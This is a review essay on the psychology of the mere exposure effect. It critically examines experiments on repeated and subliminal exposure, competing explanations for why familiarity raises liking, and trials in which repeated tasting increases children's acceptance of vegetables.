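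A more basic objection is that the researchers themselves decided which paintings were bad. *The Arbitrariness of Aesthetic Judgment* suggests using people's first ratings instead. Kinkade was the better painter by that test, so the result would be a fall in liking for the good art. Cutting makes a statistical objection in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism*. He argues that one bad artist can't represent all bad art, and that a sound design needs at least two good and two bad artists from the same period, with matching results within each pair. He accepts that exposure may work differently for good and bad art, and says he left quality out of his account only because he didn't know how to measure it.

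The follow-up studies have the same measurement problem. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) proposes repeated exposure as a rough test of whether art is bad. The researchers had considered using the painter Armen Eloyan as another bad artist, but dropped him because his paintings grew on them. If researchers remove every bad painting that improves with exposure, the rest are bound to support the theory. Someone other than the experimenters should pick the bad paintings, before anyone has looked at them repeatedly.

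### Limits on creating a liking by repetition

Epstein, Carr and colleagues (2011), in *Long-Term Habituation to Food in Obese and Nonobese Women*, served women macaroni and cheese in five sessions, either daily or weekly. The women who had it daily lost interest faster and ate less. The result concerns wanting and intake more than liking, but it suggests that spacing out exposures is safer when trying to create a liking. Cutting's results are consistent with this, since he never showed the same slide on successive days, but he had no group that saw the slides close together.

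Mixing in other items also helps. Bornstein's review found no significant exposure effect in experiments that showed people a single item repeatedly. But people like an item less when the others appear more often. Mrkva and Van Boven compared earlier experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, average liking for these characters was 0.77 when the others in the session appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Exhaustion in the longest sessions may explain these results, so they ran their own experiment, which varied how often an item appeared separately from how often it appeared relative to the others. Only relative frequency significantly affected liking. If that holds outside the laboratory, a gallery can't make visitors fond of all its works by showing every one more often.

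Coming to like one picture may not make people like similar ones. Nanay notes that the painting experiments tested only the pictures people had seen, so they don't show that seeing one Sisley landscape makes people like another one more. Cutting replies that Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc (2000) found that liking also increased for unfamiliar characters and shapes of the same kind, though less than for the ones people had seen.

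It is useful to measure attitudes before exposure begins, because a mild dislike may soften with repetition while a strong one gets worse. Repetition can also reduce liking for things people rated well at first. Kinkade's paintings were initially better liked than Millais's, and only a comparison with students who hadn't seen them in class showed that repetition had made people like them less.

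## Experiments on exposure without awareness

Suppose a man passes the same tea poster every morning and comes to like the brand without being aware of it. This could mean that he never consciously saw the poster, that he saw it and forgot it, or that he remembers it but does not know it changed his taste in tea. Researchers have often assumed that people who do not remember seeing something never consciously saw it, and much of the dispute in this field is about whether that assumption is justified.

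Psychologists use masked presentation to test whether people can come to like something they never saw. They show an image so briefly, or obscure it so much with another image, that people do not report seeing it.

### Octagons shown for one millisecond

In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*, Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980) randomly generated 20 irregular octagons and split them into two sets of ten. Half of the 24 participants saw one set and half saw the other, so the shapes that were old for one group were new for the other. Each octagon appeared five times, in random order, for one millisecond each time, through filters that dimmed it. In earlier trials with other people, the researchers had weakened the images until recognition fell to chance. They told participants that they wouldn't really be able to see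 what was on the slides, but asked them to watch closely and acknowledge each flash aloud.

Participants then saw ten pairs of octagons, each with one old and one new, for one second per pair. They said which octagon they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. Half of them answered the liking questions first. Overall, participants picked the old octagon as the familiar one 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but they preferred it 60% of the time.

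Participants also rated their confidence in their choices. When they said they were guessing, they chose the old shape about half the time, both when asked which shape they liked and when asked which they had seen before. When they were sure or half-sure which shape they liked, they chose the old one at least 60% of the time. They were no more accurate about which shape they had seen before when they were sure than when they were guessing.

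The published test gives p < .01 for the preference, but this overstates the evidence. The paper's chi-square value of 8.44 comes from treating the 240 choices, 143 of them for the old shape, as if a different person had made each one. Only 24 people took part, making ten choices each, and one person's choices may be related.

A more cautious method is to count each person once. Sixteen of the 24 preferred the old shapes overall. If the other eight count against the effect, the sign test gives a p of about 0.15, which is the probability that 24 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 8, in either direction. The result could therefore easily be chance. But this test is too strict, because it ignores how strongly each person leaned, and some of the eight may have split their choices five to five. If four of them did, leaving them out would make the count 16 to 4 and p about 0.01.

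The evidence that liking and recognition differed is stronger. Seventeen people picked out the old shapes more often when judging liking than when judging recognition, and four did the reverse. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Still, 240 choices can't show that recognition was exactly at chance. Even if the choices were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 54%, so participants may have had a slight memory of the shapes.

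### Whether briefer exposures work better

Some later results suggested that awareness weakens the effect of exposure on liking. *Exposure Is Not Enough* (De Zilva, Vu and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1992 study in which Bornstein and D'Agostino showed people some images for 5 milliseconds and others for 500, up to 20 times each. Repetition improved recognition only for the images shown for 500 milliseconds. It increased liking for both sets, but more for the images shown for 5 milliseconds. Bornstein's earlier pooled results also showed larger effects for subliminal images.

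However, Stafford and Grimes (2012) point out in *Memory enhances the mere exposure effect* that the pooled comparison sets only nine subliminal studies against more than 200 others. They add that Bornstein first attributed the difference to boredom, since people may tire less quickly of images they can hardly see. The 1992 study can't separate these explanations either, because the images that were harder to see were also shown for a hundredth of the time. The difference also doesn't always appear, as in a 1995 study by Murphy, Monahan and Zajonc, where repetition increased liking by similar amounts at short and long durations.

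In *Subliminal Mere Exposure*, Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc later tested whether the effect spreads beyond the images shown. In their first study, 74 students saw 25 flashes of Chinese characters, each lasting 5 milliseconds and followed by a mask of dots. Some students saw 25 different characters, and others saw five characters five times each. Those who saw repetitions then reported a better mood, averaging 3.67 on a five-point scale from sad to happy, compared with 3.21 for the others.

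In the second study, students rated old images, new ones of the same kind, and new ones of a different kind (polygons for those who had seen characters, and vice versa). Students who had seen repeated images rated all three higher. Across both groups, old images averaged 3.03 and similar new ones 2.94, a gap that could be due to chance.

Repetition may therefore make people feel slightly better about whatever they see next. But mood can't explain the octagon result, because a better mood should make the old and new shapes in a pair equally attractive. Monahan and colleagues also don't report checking whether their students had glimpsed the characters. They relied on the 5-millisecond duration, which earlier researchers had used.

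Other laboratories did not find the effect. Fox and Burns, in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, ran three experiments to test whether it also occurs with meaningful images. Meaning made no difference, and people didn't come to like the images they failed to recognise. Newell and Shanks (2007) compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds in three experiments. According to de Zilva and colleagues, liking rose only for the images that people had seen longest and most often, which were also the ones they recognised best. Neither study refutes the octagon experiment, which used exposures much shorter than 40 milliseconds. But the effect failed to appear in six experiments, so it is less dependable than Monahan and colleagues suggested when they called it "reliable and replicable".

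### Asking people what they see each time

Most of these researchers tested awareness by asking people, after all the exposures, which images they recognised. De Zilva and colleagues object that this measures memory. Someone may glimpse a shape and forget it a few minutes later.

They used continuous flash suppression, in which one eye sees an image while the other sees rapidly changing patterns, and the person is usually aware only of the patterns. This can hide an image for a second or more, so hidden and visible images can be shown for the same length of time. That avoids the main flaw in the comparison of 5- and 500-millisecond exposures.

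In the first experiment, 1,005 psychology students wore glasses with one red and one green lens and looked at meaningless outlines, each of which appeared 0, 1, 10 or 20 times. To make an outline visible, the researchers showed it to both eyes. After every exposure, students pressed a key to report whether they had seen an outline. If a student ever reported seeing one that should have been hidden, the researchers dropped that outline from the student's data. They included eight trials with no outline and excluded 73 students who too often reported seeing one.

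The second experiment followed the same steps with photographs of faces and 240 new students. The numbers in brackets show how many students had usable data for each comparison.

| | Outlines | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in liking when visible (d) | 0.17 (842) | 0.86 (188) |
| Rise in liking when hidden (d) | 0.02 (597) | 0.06 (78) |
| p for the difference between visible and hidden | .23 (544) | .01 (65) |

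These values of d appear to be based on how much the trend varied from person to person, so they aren't comparable with the 0.54 calculated from Bornstein's average.

Repetition significantly increased liking for visible outlines (p = .02) but not for hidden ones (p = .78). The difference between these two effects was not significant, so the result does not prove that people have to see an image before exposure can affect them. De Zilva's team accept that this experiment alone supports no strong conclusion. The outlines were hard to tell apart, which may be why the effect was so small even when students could see them.

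The difference between visible and hidden images was significant for faces, though not in the first experiment. The result rests on only 65 students, because 64% of the sample saw at least one face that should have been hidden. In the first experiment, 36% saw at least one image that should have been hidden. De Zilva and colleagues argue that a recognition test at the end would have excluded none of these people, and that earlier studies may have counted many like them as unaware. Students did like hidden images slightly more if they had glimpsed them more often, but the correlations were only 0.04 for outlines and 0.14 for faces, so occasional glimpses may not be enough to explain the earlier findings.

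Some students might have pressed the key for "not seen" after partly seeing a face. Liking for the hidden faces didn't rise, so this is less serious than it would have been if it had. A bigger worry is that flash suppression may hide images too well. De Zilva's team acknowledge that the brain may process little more than the simplest features of a suppressed image, and that it may process a briefly flashed image more fully. If so, the experiments show that this kind of hidden exposure has little or no effect on liking, but the octagons shown for one millisecond could still have affected it.

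### Things people have seen but don't recognise

There is better evidence that people can come to like something they saw and then forgot. Cutting's students said they recognised hardly any of the Impressionist paintings he showed them, yet they preferred the ones that books reproduced more often. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc cite a 1979 experiment by Wilson, who played different sounds into each ear. People came to like the sounds they had heard repeatedly, even though the divided listening had made them poor at recognising those sounds.

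Stafford and Grimes tested whether recognition strengthens or weakens the mere exposure effect. They put ten unfamiliar brand logos in plain view in the corner of the slides for three psychology lectures. Each logo appeared nine times, for about two minutes in total. Three days after the last exposure, 230 students looked at pairs of old and new logos and chose the one they preferred and the one they remembered. They preferred the old logo about 60% of the time and correctly recognised it 57% of the time. Students tended to prefer old logos even when they didn't recognise them, but the preference was stronger when they did.

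This is hard to reconcile with theories in which recognition weakens the effect, such as the idea that people mistake ease of perception for liking unless they can trace it to an earlier exposure. But it doesn't show that remembering a logo makes people like it. When students were sure they remembered a logo that was in fact new, they preferred it 62.8% of the time, which real memory can't explain. A false sense of familiarity may have made the logo attractive, or students may have liked it first and assumed they had seen it before.

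Another weakness is that every participant was exposed to the same ten logos, which may have been more appealing than the new ones to begin with. Stafford and Grimes reduced this risk by choosing logos that other people had rated as neutral and adjusting for the remaining differences. Swapping the exposed and new sets for some participants would have removed it.

### Not knowing what changed one's liking

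People can see something, remember it, and still not know that repetition has made them like it. This can happen without masking, and may have happened to the man with the tea poster.

Monahan and colleagues believe that people are typically unaware of the link between repetition and liking, though their evidence is indirect. In their 1995 study, they showed people a smiling or angry face just before a Chinese character. The face influenced ratings of the character less when people could see it clearly, perhaps because they guessed its purpose and tried to ignore it. Repetition increased liking just as much when people could see it, so they don't seem to have tried to resist its influence.

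In a 1994 study that de Zilva and colleagues describe, Bornstein and D'Agostino found a weaker exposure effect when they told people that they had seen all the test images before, and a stronger one when they said that all were new. People may discount some of their liking when they have a reason to attribute it to familiarity, which would mean that the effect is not entirely beyond their control.

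### How the awareness test can decide the result

A large replication in evaluative conditioning shows that the results depend heavily on how researchers define "unaware". In the surveillance task, which Olson and Fazio introduced in 2001, people watch a stream of images and press a key whenever a target character appears. One unfamiliar Pokémon repeatedly appears beside pleasant words and pictures, and another beside unpleasant ones. People tend to prefer the first Pokémon afterwards. Researchers have cited this result as evidence that the pairings affect preferences even in people who never noticed them.

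Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated Olson and Fazio's experiment with 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. They first excluded people who were aware of the pairings under Olson and Fazio's own rule, which counts people as aware only if they correctly describe both pairings in reply to open questions, such as whether they noticed anything out of the ordinary. Among the remaining 1,340 people, the effect was small but significant, at 0.12 on a scale almost identical to d. Under three stricter rules, it was between 0.03 and 0.05 and not significant. But the results under the four rules didn't differ significantly. Olson and Fazio regarded this as an unqualified replication, while some of their co-authors drew the opposite conclusion.

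Seven of those co-authors reanalysed the data. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, point out that the comparison between rules was misleading because the groups overlapped. A stricter version of the original rule left 1,007 people, all of whom were also among the 1,340. So the researchers divided people into three separate groups:

| What people reported | Number | Effect |
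| --- | --- | --- |
| Both pairings, correctly | 110 | 0.31 |
| Something about the pairings, but not all of it | 333 | 0.36 |
| Nothing about the pairings | 1,007 | 0.05 |

The last two groups both count as unaware under the original rule. Their weighted average effect is (333 × 0.36 + 1,007 × 0.05) / 1,340, or about 0.13, which is close to the 0.12 that Moran and colleagues reported. About 70% of that average comes from the 333 people who had noticed something. Kurdi's team then excluded everyone who counted as aware under any of the four rules. Among the remaining 665 people, the effect was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.1 either way.

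That last figure may be slightly too low. Someone who likes a Pokémon might infer from her liking that it had appeared with pleasant pictures, and a strict rule would then exclude her. Different rules also classified different people as aware, and under one of them the share counted as aware ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another. Kurdi and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out unconscious learning in general. They note that questions at the end of a session test what people remember and are willing to report, which may be less than they noticed at the time.

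The surveillance task pairs a character with something pleasant, so its failure is not direct evidence against mere exposure. Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc also used a better test of awareness than an open question, because their participants had to choose an octagon even if they thought they were guessing. But they tested participants only after the last flash, when someone who had glimpsed a shape could have forgotten it. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same one-millisecond flashes and ask participants after each one whether they had seen a shape.

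## Experiments that test why familiarity raises liking

Theories of the mere exposure effect disagree about whether people have to notice or remember something to come to like it, and about how repetition leads to liking. The most useful experiments are therefore those in which two theories predict different results. Kirby (2014) points out in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, a master's thesis in psychology, that Zajonc presented the effect in 1968 without a theory to explain it, and suggests that this may be why it met so little opposition.

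### Wariness and tedium

Zajonc later favoured an explanation based on safety. People and animals are slightly wary of anything new because it might be dangerous. Each time they meet it and nothing bad happens, they become less wary and like it more. In *Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (2001) treats this as a form of classical conditioning, in which a signal takes on the value of whatever follows it. Here, the signal is the new thing, and nothing unpleasant follows it. The idea is close to "learned safety", James Kalat and Paul Rozin's term for how a rat comes to accept a new food after eating some and not falling ill.

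If repeated harmless encounters with a thing are enough to make a person like it, liking should depend on how many encounters they have had, whatever else they have seen in the meantime. Whether they consciously remember the encounters shouldn't matter. Zajonc cites exposure effects in other species and even before birth, which fit a theory in which liking requires so little thought.

There is little direct evidence that people become less wary of things they see repeatedly. In Mrkva and Van Boven's first experiment, 100 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how uneasy they felt about Chinese characters, Turkish words and pieces of an abstract painting. The average was 2.00 for items they had never seen and 1.77 for items they had seen nine times. That drop was statistically reliable, but people weren't very uneasy to begin with, and in a second experiment with 105 people their unease did not fall.

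If people like familiar things because those things feel safe, they might like them more when in a bad mood. *Mere Exposure Effect Is Sometimes Insensitive to Mood Inductions* reports four experiments that put people in a good or bad mood before or after they saw the items. The exposure effect appeared consistently, but mood did not change it. This is only weak evidence against the safety theory, because being in a bad mood is not the same as feeling threatened.

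Disliked things are a bigger problem for the theory that familiarity raises liking by reducing wariness. People have more wariness to lose when they look at an unpleasant picture than a neutral one, so the theory seems to predict a larger rise in liking for the unpleasant picture, but experimenters usually find a smaller one.

Berlyne's two-factor theory can also explain why liking falls, since it sets the benefits of learning against growing tedium. A simple version of this idea, with invented numbers, is

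liking = 2(1 − e^(−n/5)) − 0.05n

where n is the number of exposures. The first term is the benefit of learning, which can never exceed 2 points. The second is tedium, which costs 0.05 points per exposure. Liking peaks at about 1.2 points after ten exposures and is back to zero after forty. If a complex picture is half as tedious, its peak comes at about fourteen exposures. And if a break removes the tedium but not the learning, someone who has seen the picture forty times will like it by almost the full 2 points, which is more than at any time during the exposures.

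None of the other theories clearly predicts such a rebound, so a second rating after a break would be a good test. Bornstein's results on delays and on complex images are consistent with the theory. Its weakness is that it can fit almost any curve if researchers are free to choose how fast people learn and how fast they tire. It also doesn't explain why learning should be pleasant, so it is compatible with several of the other explanations.

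### Ease that is pleasant, and ease that people mistake for liking

Processing fluency is the ease with which the mind takes in a stimulus, and repetition increases it. Winkielman and Cacioppo argued in 2001 that this ease is pleasant in itself, so a person who takes in a face without effort feels a little pleasure even if no one asks for her opinion of it.

Bornstein and D'Agostino proposed in 1994 that people mistake the ease of perceiving something familiar for liking it. When an experimenter asks someone how much she likes a shape she has seen before, she finds it easy to take in and concludes that she must like it. If she remembers seeing it, she has a better explanation for the ease and discounts it. So the effect of exposure on liking should be weaker for things people recognise, and it should not appear unless someone asks for a judgement. Exposure should also affect judgements of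 other qualities, because people could mistake ease for almost any quality.

Winkielman and Cacioppo recorded activity in people's facial muscles and found signs of smiling at pictures that were easy to process. This suggests that ease is pleasant, but it is unclear how well such responses measure liking. Mrkva and Van Boven made some words and characters easier to read by increasing their contrast with the background. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the easier ones 0.32 on average and the others 0.05. This shows that ease can raise liking without repetition, but it doesn't show which of the two theories is right.

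If people mistake the ease of processing a familiar image for liking it, that would explain why telling them they have seen all the images before weakens the effect. Repetition can also make people judge a thing to be brighter or more typical of its kind, which is hard to explain if easy processing simply feels good.

Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, tested whether the effect appears when people aren't asked for their opinion. They analysed data from 2,896 visitors to a research website. In the first two experiments, people saw one invented word between two and twelve times, and another once or not at all. They then took the Implicit Association Test, in which they sorted these words, along with words like "glorious" and "nasty", by pressing one of two keys. People who sort faster when the frequent word shares a key with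 the good words presumably prefer it. The test showed a small preference for the frequent word in both experiments (d = 0.15 and 0.18). Only half of the people in the second experiment took this test, and they all took it before rating how much they liked the words.

That counts against misattribution, at least the version that requires an explicit question. It is also a problem for both fluency theories, because people saw each word dozens of times while sorting. By the end, both words should have been easy to process, yet the preference persisted.

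The other implicit tests are less helpful. In the third experiment, people saw a food brand for a fraction of a second and then judged whether a Chinese character was pleasant. They said "pleasant" about one percentage point more often after seeing a more frequent brand, but this test does require a judgement, and people could mistake ease for pleasantness when they make it. A third kind of test, which measured how quickly people classified good and bad words after seeing an invented word, showed no effect and was the least reliable of the three.

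### Inference from how often something appears

People may also infer, perhaps quickly and without much thought, that something they meet often must be safe or good. On this view, they need to know that one thing is more common than another, but they don't need to see either repeatedly. Someone who is only told that a word will be common could draw the same conclusion.

This prediction distinguishes the inference explanation from those based on fluency and learned safety, and it has good support. *The Mere Exposure Instruction Effect* (2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports seven experiments in which people learned that one item would appear often and another rarely. They came to prefer the item they expected to see often, even though they hadn't seen it repeatedly. So believing that an item is frequent can be enough to change how much people like it, though actual repetition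 may also work in some other way.

At the end of the 2019 experiments, Van Dessel and colleagues asked people how often they had seen each item. The preference was clear among those who knew which item had appeared more often, which is the opposite of what misattribution predicts. But this supports inference less than it seems to. When the researchers pooled their main implicit tests, the average preference was 0.11 standard deviations among people who remembered correctly, 0.08 among those who thought both items had appeared equally often, and 0.01 among those who had the order backwards. The second group had no difference in frequency to reason from, yet their preference was almost as strong as the first group's. Inference also predicts that people who had the order backwards would prefer the item they had seen less often, but they showed almost no preference.

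Good memory for which word appeared more often may also be a by-product of familiarity. If a word feels familiar, a person may both like it and guess that she saw it more often. Van Dessel's team accept that they can't rule this out with a single question at the end.

Their results also suggest an explanation of the inverted U other than boredom. Among people who remembered the frequencies, those who had seen one word twice and the other never rated the first 0.38 points higher on a nine-point scale. Those who had seen one word twelve times and the other once did not rate the first significantly higher, but the Implicit Association Test still showed a preference for it. The researchers suggest that these people noticed how much more often they had seen one word and decided that this was a poor reason to like it. The comparison between the groups isn't clean, because only the first group was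 comparing a word they had seen with one they hadn't.

### Rehearsal

Kirby tested whether liking depends on what people do mentally with an item as well as on seeing it. In one experiment, 352 students saw eight letters nine times each while keeping four of them in mind. Half pressed the space bar when one of those four appeared, and half when one of the other letters did, so that pressing a key could not explain the result. Students preferred the letters they had kept in mind, both on the Implicit Association Test (d = 0.84) and when choosing the more attractive of two letters (d = 0.34). The effects were larger for abstract images.

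The number of exposures can't explain these big differences, because every letter appeared equally often. Kirby's last two experiments make it less likely that students had come to dislike the letters they had to ignore. These experiments included new items for comparison, and students liked items they had only seen better than new ones, and liked rehearsed items best. The pattern was clear for pronounceable strings such as "nedag" and less consistent for images. So rehearsal seems to add to the effect of exposure without replacing it.

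Kirby argues that misattribution can't explain the greater liking for rehearsed items, since people should discount the ease of processing items they have worked to remember. Other theories fit the results more easily. Students thought they had seen the merely seen items about 16 times and the rehearsed ones about 19 times, so greater ease or an inference from apparent frequency could have made students like the rehearsed ones more.

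The rehearsed items also mattered for the task. In an experiment by Mrkva and Van Boven, people pressed a key whenever a target appeared, and later rated targets 0.69 on average and other items 0.04. Nine exposures had no significant effect on liking. Mrkva and Van Boven think people liked the targets because they stood out, but concede that finding a target may simply be rewarding. The same could be true of Kirby's letters.

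### Standing out from other items

Mrkva and Van Boven's own theory is that repetition makes a thing more salient, and that people like what stands out. Because a thing stands out only in comparison with others, nine exposures should raise liking for an item more when the other items appear three times than when they appear 27 times. If liking instead builds up as exposures pass without harm, the frequency of the other items should make no difference. Zajonc had said that liking depends on the absolute number of exposures.

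They tested this with 400 participants by comparing two ways of varying exposure. Some participants saw a mixture of items, with some items shown more often than others. The rest saw two items per slideshow, both shown equally often (one, three or nine times, depending on the group). The table shows average liking on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Times seen | Other items appeared more or less often | Both items appeared equally often |
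| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Liking rose by 0.52 points in the mixture but only by 0.22 when both items appeared equally often. The smaller rise was still significant, so absolute exposure had some effect here. An item that people saw once, when no other item appeared more often, also scored higher than one they saw three times in a mixture.

In the next experiment, only relative exposure had a significant effect on liking. The 192 participants saw slideshows of six items. One group saw each item one, three or nine times, and the other saw each item nine, 18 or 27 times, so nine exposures was the highest frequency in the first group and the lowest in the second. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the other items appeared less often.

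The main analysis is a regression that estimates the effects of an item's rank (−1, 0 or 1) and its number of exposures at the same time, rather than a direct comparison of the two sets of nine-exposure items. The coefficient for rank was 0.20, so an item seen nine times should score about 0.40 points higher when it is the most frequent than when it is the least frequent. The unadjusted averages were closer together, at 0.22 for the most frequent items and 0.05 for the least frequent. Rank and number of exposures have a correlation of about 0.6 in this design, which makes their effects harder to separate. Mrkva and Van Boven acknowledge that finding no significant effect of absolute exposure does not mean that there is none.

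Fatigue may have contributed to the difference. People in the high-frequency group watched 108 slides per set, compared with 26 in the other group, and could have given lower ratings by the end.

The result supports salience over theories in which only the absolute number of exposures matters, but other explanations also fit. Mrkva and Van Boven point out that people may judge ease relative to what they expect, so fluency could produce the same pattern. Inference could too, because people can tell that an item is frequent only by comparing it with others.

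Their final experiment was a stronger test because it made something stand out without showing it more often. The researchers showed 180 people nine words or characters together on a screen, one in a different shade of grey. People rated the odd one out 0.51 on average and the others 0.15. Legibility, which the researchers varied separately, had an effect of about the same size. Salience and ease can therefore each increase liking, though a change of colour may not make things stand out in the same way as repetition does.

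### What the mediation analyses cannot prove

Mrkva and Van Boven also used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the exposure effect passes through salience, or how much an item stands out. The method multiplies the effect of exposure on salience by the relation between salience and liking when exposure is held constant. In their first experiment, the product for salience was 0.10, out of a total effect of 0.27. The products for ease and for reduced unease were 0.03 each.

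This evidence for salience is correlational, because the researchers controlled how often people saw each item but not how much it stood out to them. Liking an item may have led people to say it stood out, or they may have paid closer attention to some items and rated those higher on both salience and liking. Mrkva and Van Boven also ran the analysis in reverse, with liking leading to salience, and got smaller estimates. That fits their theory but can't establish which came first.

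The comparison between salience and ease of processing also depends on how well people can report each. It is probably easier to say whether a word stood out than how easy it was to process, and a poorly measured cause will look weaker in this kind of analysis. In a later experiment, the researchers asked two questions about each explanation and matched their wording. Salience still looked like the stronger explanation, but people may not be able to observe how easily they process a word, even when the questions are better worded. The analyses also left out inference from frequency.

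### Whether the person has learned something true

If familiarity raises liking by reducing wariness, a person who comes to like something has learned something true about it, because repeated encounters without harm are evidence that it is harmless, at least in the short run. This matters more for an unfamiliar berry than for a Chinese character, which poses no danger. Two-factor theory also implies that the person has learned something true, if "learning" means noticing more of what is in a picture.

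People who infer from frequency that a thing is good may be roughly right about how often they have seen it but wrong about its quality, especially if an advertiser arranged the repetition. Rehearsal helps someone remember what a thing looks like without giving her a reason to think well of it. Salience depends on what else is nearby, so the same picture might lose its appeal in a different room. If ease is pleasant in itself, the pleasure is real but is no evidence of the object's quality. If people mistake ease for liking, they are also wrong about their own reaction.

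More than one of these processes may operate at once. The table below compares each explanation with the main findings. The entries in the masked exposure column apply only if that effect is real, which is doubtful. Misattribution fits the findings in the table well, but it does not easily explain the evidence that people who remember an item often like it more.

| Explanation | Inverted U | Larger effect in mixed than in single-item sequences | Liking for masked items | Little or no gain for disliked items | Relative exposure matters |
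| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced wariness | No, liking should level off | No | Yes | No | No |
| Learning and tedium | Yes | Yes, one item alone is more tedious | Yes, brief flashes cause little tedium | Not without a further assumption | No, except through fatigue |
| Ease is pleasant | No, liking should level off | Only if people judge ease by comparison | Yes | No | Only if people judge ease by comparison |
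| Ease mistaken for liking | Yes, if people notice the repetition and discount it | Yes, repetition of one item is obvious | Yes, most strongly | Possibly, if people mistake ease for dislike | Only if people judge ease by comparison |
| Inference from frequency | Possibly, if people reject frequency as a reason | Yes, people need a comparison | Hard to explain | Possibly, since a common threat is worse | Yes |
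| Rehearsal | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Salience | Only if salience fades with heavy repetition | Yes | Hard to explain | Yes, more extreme opinions offset the gain | Yes |

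## Tasting trials with infants and children

Children have more reason to be wary of a new food than adults have to be wary of shapes in a laboratory, and they have to put the food in their mouths. In the 1980s, the American psychologist Leann Birch and her colleagues began to test whether repeated exposure also makes children like new foods more. Hendy et al. (2005) cite their studies, among others, for the common advice that children need eight to ten tastings before they like a food more.

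### Looking and tasting

In 1987 Birch's team tested whether looking at a food increases children's liking for it as much as tasting it does. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* (Mura Paroche, Caton and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. Forty-three children, aged from almost two to almost six, repeatedly looked at or tasted six unfamiliar fruits, 5, 10 or 15 times each, and had no exposure to a seventh. They then chose the fruit they liked better from each of the 21 possible pairs, judging by looks or by taste.

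Children who had only looked at a fruit came to prefer its appearance, but this preference disappeared when they judged by taste. Tasting a fruit repeatedly made children like its taste more. The result fits learned safety, since a person has to eat a food to learn that it does no harm. But it doesn't rule out explanations based on fluency, because looking at a fruit doesn't make its taste easier to process.

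Looking may still help by getting a child to take the first bite. *Developing Healthy Food Preferences in Preschool Children* (Nekitsing, Hetherington and Blundell-Birtill, 2018) describes a study in which toddlers looked at a picture book about an unfamiliar vegetable every day for two weeks. The toddlers then ate more of that vegetable than of another, and needed less encouragement to taste it. Johnson and Johnson report two trials of vegetable e-books that followed the same procedure but had different results. In Britain, children's liking rose more for the vegetable in the book than for a comparison vegetable, but in Italy it rose by similar amounts for both.

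### Vegetables that mothers had given up on

In a 2007 trial, Maier and colleagues recruited 49 German infants, about seven months old, who disliked a vegetable so much that their mothers had decided not to offer it again. The infants got this vegetable and a well-liked one on alternate days for 16 days. By the eighth offer, they ate about as much of the disliked vegetable as of the liked one. Nine months later, mothers rated 63% of the initially disliked vegetables as liked.

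The liked vegetable is a useful comparison, because infants who were just getting hungrier should have eaten more of both. But the improvement could still partly reflect the tendency of low scores to rise on a second test, since mothers had picked the disliked vegetable when their infants were responding badly to it. A group whose mothers waited 16 days before offering it again would have shown how many infants came to accept it without repeated tasting. Still, more than 80% of the infants in the German trial and a matching French one came to eat and like the disliked vegetable as much as the liked one, which is a large share to attribute to bad days at the first test.

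In *The Lasting Influences of Early Food-Related Variety Experience* (2016), Maier-Nöth, Schaal and colleagues followed the 49 German infants and the 40 from Dijon, France, until they were six.

| Age | Children still in the study | Parents still offered the vegetable | Child liked it | Share of those offered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 months | 80 | 72 | 57 | 79% |
| 3 years | 62 | 59 | 43 | 73% |
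| 6 years | 53 | 49 | 28 | 57% |

The last column leaves out children who had left the study or were no longer given the vegetable. Of all 89 infants who started, 64% were known to like it at 15 months and 31% at six years. If all the missing children liked it too, the figure at six would be 76%, so the true share is between 31% and 76%. The column's 57% may be too high if some parents stopped offering the vegetable because their child refused it.

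The fall after age three may partly reflect a change of method. Mothers reported their children's liking at the earlier ages, but the six-year-olds tasted the vegetable and rated it themselves. By then it was served boiled with butter and salt instead of as a purée. A larger problem is the lack of a control group, since many six-year-olds like green beans without special treatment in infancy. Maier-Nöth and colleagues acknowledge this, yet conclude that eight offers reliably increase liking for up to six years, which their design can't establish.

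The same children had earlier taken part in an experiment on variety. For nine days, one group ate carrot purée. A second group ate artichoke, green beans and pumpkin for three days each, and a third ate the same three vegetables but changed vegetable every day. At six, children from the third group ate an average of 14.1 g of new vegetables, compared with 4.3 g in the second group and 3.2 g in the first. The second and third groups had eaten the same vegetables equally often, so the order alone would have to explain the threefold difference between them six years later. That is hard to believe because only 75 of 147 children remained and mothers' reports showed no clear effect of variety at 15 months or three years. *Complementary Feeding Strategies to Facilitate Acceptance of Fruits and Vegetables* describes a randomised trial in Britain, Greece and Portugal in which parents got advice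 on offering a variety of vegetables. Infants in Britain and Greece accepted an unfamiliar vegetable better at first, but the advantage had gone by the later follow-ups, at six and nine months.

### Stickers and praise

Older children can refuse to taste at all, so many parents offer rewards. The British programme Tiny Tastes came out of a trial by Cooke and colleagues that compared rewarded and unrewarded tasting in children aged four to six. *Eating Veggies Is Fun!* (Maxwell, Castillo and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial's procedure. Each child rated six vegetables, and the one that came fourth became the target, so that it was one the child mildly disliked. Three groups tasted a small piece of their target in 12 individual sessions over three weeks. One group got a sticker for tasting it, one got praise and one got neither. A fourth group had no sessions.

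Liking rose more in all three tasting groups than in the group with no sessions, and the gain lasted at least three months. The three tasting groups didn't differ significantly from one another in liking. Children who had received stickers or praise were still eating more of the vegetable after three months, but the increase in intake from unrewarded tasting was no longer statistically significant.

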